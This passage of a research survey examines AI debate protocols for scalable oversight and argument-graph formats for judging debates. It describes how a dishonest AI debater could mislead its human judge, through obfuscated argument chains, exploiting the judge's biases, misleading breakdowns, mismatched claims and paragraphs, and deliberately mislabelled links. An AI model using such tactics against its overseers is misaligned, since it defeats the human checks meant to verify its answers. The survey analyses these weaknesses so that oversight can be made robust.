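Even stable arguments may provide only a weak training signal, because the advantage that training would have to detect can be very small. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate moves to a subclaim. With d = 3, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

The estimator may also need much more computing power than the prover. The proof's upper limit on this power contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. A practical system might need less than the upper limit. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, and it depends on the estimator adapting to the particular prover it faces.

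These proofs are delicate. The first version defined stability in terms of each subclaim's conditional probability, given that the earlier subclaims are true, and this made the main theorem wrong. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability.

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, but did not think it solved the examples in her original account. She read the condition as ruling out any argument in which errors accumulate from step to step. The corrected definition allows some accumulation but requires a larger ρ. The obfuscated physics arguments and the honest ones that resembled them were long chains of this kind, however, so her objection still seems to hold for most of them.

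Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports the truth. Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is independent, which was hard even for the small clues about the footbridge's piers.

One reader of the summary asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have similar knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that the protection fails against a much stronger prover. Readers also raised the problem of systematic bias in the human judge. If people always find cheerful claims more plausible than gloomy ones, the prover can exploit this, because it controls both the wording of its subclaims and the choice of what to discuss next. Irving agreed that this was a big issue.

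### Picking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater, Alice, divides the question into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Her opponent, Bob, checks how easily a few errors among them could change the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to such errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking one that affects the conclusion more. They repeat the process on that subclaim until the judge can settle what remains.

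Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a method, and that a majority is enough to justify it. If her conclusion is false, no more than 49 papers really support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, knowing nothing about the papers, and have a better than one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 support the method, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it can fall to one in 50. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

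Over several levels these chances multiply. If ρ is 4 and the debate goes down three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each run. About 300 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would give him a 99 per cent chance of catching it. Checking every claim at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 parts at each of three levels would take about 970,000 judgements.

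This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for each individual question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. Bob's method doesn't require him to adapt to Alice or to produce probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth.

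The proof assumes the human judge's answers are correct. If a judge wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true claims, an honest Alice would have a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one of 300 runs. The protocol could allow a few losses, but it would then need more runs to distinguish a dishonest debater from an honest one who lost because the judge made a mistake.

Misleading breakdowns also remain possible. All parties must agree on a rule for combining the subclaims, and that rule must give the right answer whenever the subclaims are right. In the footbridge debate, Bob's random checks would never reveal that a list of sound parts had left out the piers. The judge has to notice the omission before the checks begin, so the protocol still depends on a human judgement about the argument as a whole.

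Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If debaters can learn about human judgement only from people's answers to questions, the number of judgements needed to verify a tree of this kind grows in proportion to ρ^d. The new protocol therefore improves the guarantee, but long, fragile arguments still take too many judgements to verify. Li and colleagues suggest that progress might come from using Bob's own ability to solve problems, or from knowing more about how people judge than can be learned from their answers. These works include no experiments with real debaters on either protocol, and Brown-Cohen and Irving regard designing a workable training setup as the biggest empirical question.

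### The same tricks in free text

Free text removes some of these openings and leaves others. The table compares the evidence for each weakness in the two kinds of format.

| Weakness | Structured formats | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered claims | A poor reply can change a computed verdict (derived) | Judges can dismiss a poor reply, but sometimes overlook good points (seen) |
| Repetition | Copies raise a DF-QuAD score (derived) | More claims went with more persuasion, though not necessarily because of repetition (seen) |
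| Misleading breakdown | True claims can support a wrong answer (seen) | Debaters can frame the question in the same way (seen) |
| Obfuscated arguments | Human debaters could build them (seen, not counted) | Debaters also used them, with less clear benefit (seen, not counted) |

A debater in free text has less need for an obfuscated argument because it can evade questions or exploit ambiguous words instead. Barnes and Christiano give examples of obfuscated arguments in unstructured debates but could not tell how much they helped. Their structured rules made evasion harder, which may be why obfuscation was easier to see in the structured debates.

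A free-text judge can also refuse to trust an argument that is too large to read. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote each other's text, which would expose unsupported steps. The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. Bowman's standard, under which the judge reports 50 per cent unless there is a fully satisfactory case, has the same effect. The judge is then safe from a flaw hidden in a million unread steps, but cannot accept a true answer that only an equally long argument can support.

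## Formats that combine prose with an argument graph

A debate format can combine prose with an argument graph. OpenAI's 2019 rules did this by having debaters write separate claims and objections, which the judge read as a text document. Other systems differ mainly in who builds the graph and when, and each arrangement adds its own kind of error.

| Who builds the graph | Kept from prose | Kept from graphs | Error it can add |
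|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model, after the debate | Debaters argue freely | Links, and the option of a computed verdict | Missing claims and wrong links |
| The judge, while reading | Debaters argue freely, and the judge sees their wording | A record of which points are still open | An early misreading distorts later notes |
| The debaters, who attach a paragraph to each claim | Hedges and explanations | Links that the debaters chose themselves | The claim and its paragraph can differ |
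| Anyone, before a writer turns the graph into prose for the judge | A familiar way of reading | A fixed set of claims | New wording changes the emphasis or hides who said what |

### Extracting a graph from finished prose

In the most common arrangement, debaters write as they like and a language model turns the transcript into a graph. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) divides this job into small steps. The model first lists the statements that matter to the argument. It can merge repeated points and rewrite each statement to make sense alone, for instance by replacing pronouns. It then picks the main conclusion, looks for statements that support or attack it, then for statements that bear on those, and so on until it has placed everything. It can also add premises that the writer left unstated.

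Debaters can still explain themselves freely, and merging repeated points would remove one way of exploiting a formula. However, some of these steps attribute claims to debaters that they never made. One test passage argues that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college needs the fees. The system adds the premise that the teacher must follow the board's orders. That is a reasonable reading, but in a debate an opponent could attack and defeat this premise even though nobody had stated it.

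Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on extraction only. On 42 short textbook arguments, averaging 332 characters, it found the right main conclusion 92.5 per cent of the time, and 80.6 per cent of the links were right. That test left out counterarguments, which are half of any debate. On much longer student essays, the system scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding links, while an older specialised system scored 55.7. The scoring was harsh, because a statement counted only if it matched the answer key's stretch of text exactly. Even when the researchers supplied the correct stretches, the score rose only to 22.9.

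The graphs also varied considerably from one run to the next, so a formula could give different verdicts on the same transcript.

Real debates give a better idea of how often a model mislabels a link. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, collected 481 pairs of statements from debates in the European Parliament. Models labelled each pair by whether one statement supported the other, attacked it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 74 per cent of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 68 per cent of the time. A small model that other researchers had trained for this kind of task was right only 21 per cent of the time.

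People found the task hard too. Coders with expertise in EU politics agreed on 76.6 per cent of the labels, so the correct label for many links is disputed. The models also saw only the two statements and the debate's title, and a reply can be hard to classify without the sentences around it. Two debaters who answer each other directly should be easier to follow than a parliament discussing many proposals at once.

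Han and colleagues built graphs from each speaker's point of view. The graphs avoid some of these difficulties, but their arguments come from a model, and the speaker might have chosen different ones.

### How one wrong link changes the verdict

Suppose the footbridge debate continues after a new inspection. Debater A says, "The bridge can reopen. Divers checked the piers in May and found the riverbed intact." Debater B replies, "The river was so muddy that they could hardly see. And several deck boards are loose." A answers, "Of course it was muddy. That's why they used sonar."

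A's answer accepts B's fact but denies that it matters. A model comparing the two statements about mud could easily mistake the answer for agreement and label it as support for B's point. The table shows the extracted graph and each claim's strength under the DF-QuAD formula, first with the correct link from claim 4 and then with that link changed to support.

| No. | Claim | Link | Base score | Final strength, correct link | Final strength, wrong link |
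|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge can reopen. (A) | top claim | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 2 | Divers found the riverbed intact in May. (A) | supports 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 3 | The river was so muddy that the divers could hardly see. (B) | attacks 2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 4 | The river was muddy, so the divers used sonar. (A) | attacks 3 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Several deck boards are loose. (B) | attacks 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

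Both versions have the same claims and base scores. With the correct link, the sonar almost eliminates B's objection, so the inspection still counts and the bridge reopens. With the wrong link, A's own reply strengthens the objection from 0.7 to 0.94. The inspection then has almost no weight, and the bridge stays closed because of the loose boards.

Reversing the link from claim 2 to claim 1 would also change the verdict, but reversing either of the other two links would not. Still, if a model labels each link correctly 74 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only 30 per cent of the time. For a graph with ten links, the figure falls to 5 per cent.

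A more detailed graph could represent A's answer better. The system by Pirozelli and colleagues can draw an attack on a link between claims instead of on a claim. Claim 4 would then attack the step from "the water was muddy" to "the inspection is unreliable", and A could agree about the mud without helping B. But only eight of their textbook arguments contained such attacks, too few to show whether the system reliably recognises them. DF-QuAD would also need changes to handle attacks on links.

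### Who can correct the graph

A simple program can find some mistakes in argument graphs. Bąba and Chudziak took graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and made damaged copies. They deleted required information, gave two items the same identifier, pointed links at items that did not exist, or made claims support each other in a circle. Their program is designed to catch all these defects and takes about a millisecond per graph. A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught nearly all of them but also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs. When they asked it the same question three times, its verdict changed on about 6 per cent of the correct graphs.

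The wrong link about the sonar would pass the program's checks, because every claim comes from the transcript, every link leads to a real claim and the links don't form a circle. Bąba and Chudziak also propose using a formula to flag any graph whose main claim is defeated or left undecided. That makes sense for an essay, because writers usually mean to support their conclusion. In a debate, the opening claim should be defeated whenever the other side is right, so the flag would be of little use.

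Someone therefore has to compare the graph with the text. Bąba and Chudziak would give this job to a language model and ask people only about the cases it cannot settle. But in their results, the model wrongly flagged 13.8 per cent of the correct graphs that contained exceptions and 5.6 per cent of those that did not, sometimes because it mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it. A's remark about the sonar is a blocking statement, so such a reviewer might even introduce the wrong link into a correct graph. Bąba and Chudziak did not test how well the model finds links with the wrong label.

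The debaters would be useful reviewers of the extracted graph, because they know what they meant and each has a reason to report mistakes that hurt their side. None of the extraction systems described here lets speakers review the graph. In a debate, both sides could see it and challenge the wording of a claim or the direction of a link by quoting the transcript. For example, A would quote "That's why they used sonar", and the judge would only have to decide whether this answers the point about the mud.

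Challenges should come before anyone computes a verdict, because a dishonest debater who could see the scores would know which reinterpretation would help most. Requiring a quotation keeps the debater from adding a new argument and calling it a correction, though an ambiguous sentence would still leave room for dispute. The judge must have the final say on challenges, and their number would need a limit so that a debater couldn't contest every link to wear the other side down.

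Another approach is to let the reader correct the graph. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who have to reach a conclusion from a collection of documents. A language model extracts a graph in which each node has one of the roles that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin identified in arguments: a claim, the evidence for it, the rule that makes the evidence relevant, support for that rule, a limit on the claim, or a condition under which the claim would fail. A's earlier hedge, "as far as anyone reported", would get its own node as a limit on the claim about the water level.

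The system never changes the extracted graph. The user builds a separate working graph from it, where they can add claims, change links and mark evidence as confirmed, questioned or rejected. The model can suggest changes, which enter the working graph only if the user accepts them. Each extracted node keeps a link to its source passage, and the system marks any rule that the model inferred and no document states. A debate judge could use the same arrangement to correct a link without erasing the original extraction, and anyone reviewing the verdict could see what the judge changed.

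Vink and colleagues tested the system's usability but did not test judging. They worked through three examples themselves and gave four professionals guided tours of about an hour each. They did not report how accurate the extraction was or compare the system with an ordinary chatbot. The system has little support for claims that hold only under certain conditions, which are common in debates.

### Notes made during the debate

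A judge can also build the structure while reading, as judges of competitive debates do when they take notes. *Debatrix* (2024), an early automated version of this approach, uses a language model to assess a debate one speech at a time. It stores the speeches and its analyses of them in separate memories, and can use both when it reaches the next speech. It scores and comments on each speech, then assesses each debater and chooses a winner. It can run this whole process separately for different aspects of the debate.

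These notes contain comments instead of marked links, so they are less structured than a graph, but the judge can return to the original wording. The danger is that each analysis builds on the previous ones. If the judge notes after B's speech that the divers saw nothing, it may read A's next remark about the mud as an admission. Sanayei and colleagues used prompts that made models list the links before ranking arguments. These prompts carry a similar risk, since a wrong link could affect the ranking.

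A debater can also keep notes of this kind. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that plans with two trees but speaks in ordinary prose. The first tree, written before the debate, contains the system's main claims, the likely replies and its answers to them. TreeDebater estimates each claim's strength by subtracting a share of the strongest reply's strength. Ten weak replies therefore lower the estimate no more than the strongest of them would alone, whereas under DF-QuAD their effects would add up. The second tree records, during the debate, which claims the opponent has attacked and which attacks still need an answer.

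The listeners never see either tree. Wang and colleagues asked people to vote before and after full debates between TreeDebater and an earlier system, Agent4Debate, which had done well with *Debatrix* as the judge. When both systems used Gemini 2.0 Flash, 46 per cent of votes moved towards TreeDebater's side and 13 per cent towards its opponent's. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. The study covered only four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek, with three voters per debate. TreeDebater also rewrote its speeches after feedback from a simulated audience, so the trees may not explain the whole difference.

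The motions had no correct answers, so this was a test of persuasion. A debater defending a false claim could use the same trees to prepare for objections or see which of its weak points the opponent had missed. The tree of unanswered attacks might be more useful to the judge, who could check it alongside the transcript to see which points still need a reply.

Making the notes may help a judge understand the debate, as drawing graphs seems to have helped students. One professional who tried Vink and colleagues' system described organising documents as "my way of learning to understand those documents", and worried about handing that work to a model. But a judge who misunderstands an argument will also record that misunderstanding in the notes.

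### Claims with prose attached

Extraction becomes unnecessary if the debaters write the graph. Each debater could write a short claim, mark the claim it supports or attacks, and attach a paragraph of explanation. A would then mark the remark about the sonar as an attack on B's point, so nobody would have to guess how the two are related. The paragraph would preserve hedges and give the judge some context for a claim too short to understand alone.

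But the claim and its paragraph may not match. Debater A could write "the riverbed is intact" as the claim and "the sonar showed no obvious damage near the two piers it covered" in the paragraph. If B disputes the claim, A can point to the more cautious paragraph, while a formula or a hurried judge uses the stronger claim. The rules would have to specify which version counts. The paragraphs would also let persuasive style sway the judge again, and a debater could still mislabel a link on purpose.

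*Tree-of-Debate* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole rounds of debate. Two language-model personas, each representing a scientific paper, argue about whose paper is better on a topic. Each node is a round of debate, and its branches lead to rounds on narrower subtopics. A branch ends when the argument stops making progress. The exchange within a node stays in prose, so an argument can develop over several sentences without a separate node for each one.

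The design is meant to bring out the reasons for a comparison between the papers, and it deliberately does not pick a winner. It would therefore need another step before a debate judge could use it, because the judge has to combine the results from different branches. Dividing a debate by subtopic could also separate arguments that belong together. If one branch covers the piers and another covers the deck, the debaters may never discuss whether the same flood damaged both.

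### Turning a graph back into prose

Reading graphs takes practice, so a system could build a graph and then write it out as ordinary text for the judge. Cerutti and colleagues examined how this would work for the radio discussion about debt between Claire Fox and Nick Dearden, but ran no experiments. The system has to decide whether to put the conclusion before or after the reasons, which arguments to join into one paragraph, and where to add words such as "therefore" and "however". Statements taken from conversation can sound awkward when a program combines them, and smoothing the wording may change their meaning.

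These choices can affect how strong an argument looks. In the debt discussion, one argument depends on the unstated premise that a certain rule is established. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that the text could either add "although we have no evidence that this is the established rule" or say that the rule is assumed to hold. The graph is the same in both cases, but the first version is more likely to make the judge doubt the argument.

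The text can also omit who said what. When Cerutti and colleagues combine the connected arguments into one paragraph, Dearden's point about saving in South Korea directly follows Fox's worry about discipline, and the result reads like one person's case. A judge would not know that Dearden had granted part of his opponent's argument, which could be the most useful fact in the exchange.

A free summary can also underrepresent one side of a debate. Cunningham and colleagues had language models summarise parliamentary debates in prose, then extracted graphs from both the transcripts and the summaries. In one debate, seven sample proposals scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the transcript's graph, meaning the speakers were fairly evenly divided. In the graph of Claude Haiku's summary, the same proposals scored between 0.82 and 1.00. For one proposal, about continuing a programme to improve regulation,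 that graph had three supporting arguments and one attack. Claude Sonnet's summary included more of the opposition, and the same proposal scored 0.54, much closer to the transcript's 0.47.

Part of this change may come from the extraction. Claude Haiku also labelled the links, and it counted a speaker's remark that isolation is not an option as support for the regulation programme, which is doubtful. But the loss of opposing arguments is visible in the summary itself. A judge who reads prose written from a graph, or any other summary of a debate, needs to be able to check the original words.

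### Whether the graph settles the verdict

In these formats, a formula can compute the verdict from the graph, the judge can read the graph as advice alongside the transcript, or the graph can serve only as an index to the transcript.

A computed verdict is easy to check. It also takes little compute, which would help in training, where a system might need thousands of verdicts. But someone who saw only the final score of 0.27 in the muddy-river example would have no reason to suspect a wrong link. Given the accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured, relying on a computed verdict seems too risky when a model extracted the graph and nobody checked it. It is easier to justify when the debaters wrote the links themselves and neither side disputes them.

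Treating the graph as advice lets the judge consider things that the links leave out. In an example from Vink and colleagues, a researcher asks whether adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing treatment improves patients' outcomes. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against. But twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice, and in a trial with patients, tumours responded in 27.7 per cent of those who received the combination and 36.0 per cent of those who received the existing treatment alone. A person who checks the sources can see that the mouse studies provide little evidence about patients. A lawyer in the same study similarly explained that a Supreme Court decision outweighs any number of lower-court decisions.

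The judge may also defer too much to the advice, especially if it includes a precise score. To guard against this, the judge could read the transcript and form an opinion before looking at the graph. The judge could also temporarily remove a source to see how much of the case depends on it. In a legal example from Vink and colleagues, setting aside one official report removed half of the evidence for a claim.

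The graph has a smaller role when it serves only as an index. It would list the main claims, show where each one appears in the transcript, and point out objections that seem to have no reply. The judge would still decide from the debaters' own words. If the index wrongly listed the sonar remark as support for B, a judge who followed the reference would read "That's why they used sonar" and could see the mistake. The judge would also see every hedge, but would have to deal with the original prose's length and persuasive style.

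A missing link could still mislead a judge, who might trust the index and conclude that A had never answered. Links are not much easier to find when their labels are ignored. On medical abstracts, with the correct statements supplied, the system by Pirozelli and colleagues scored 51.5 for finding links and 46.2 when it also had to label them correctly. An index should therefore never mark a point as "conceded" because it has no linked reply. It should use "no reply found", so that the judge knows to look again.

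Researchers could compare the three uses by planting wrong links in otherwise correct graphs of debates with known answers. Some judges would receive the computed verdict, some the graph with the transcript, and some only the index. Counting the wrong verdicts caused by each planted error would show how well the original prose protects against errors in the graph. Repeating the debates with correct graphs would show whether the graph is worth having.
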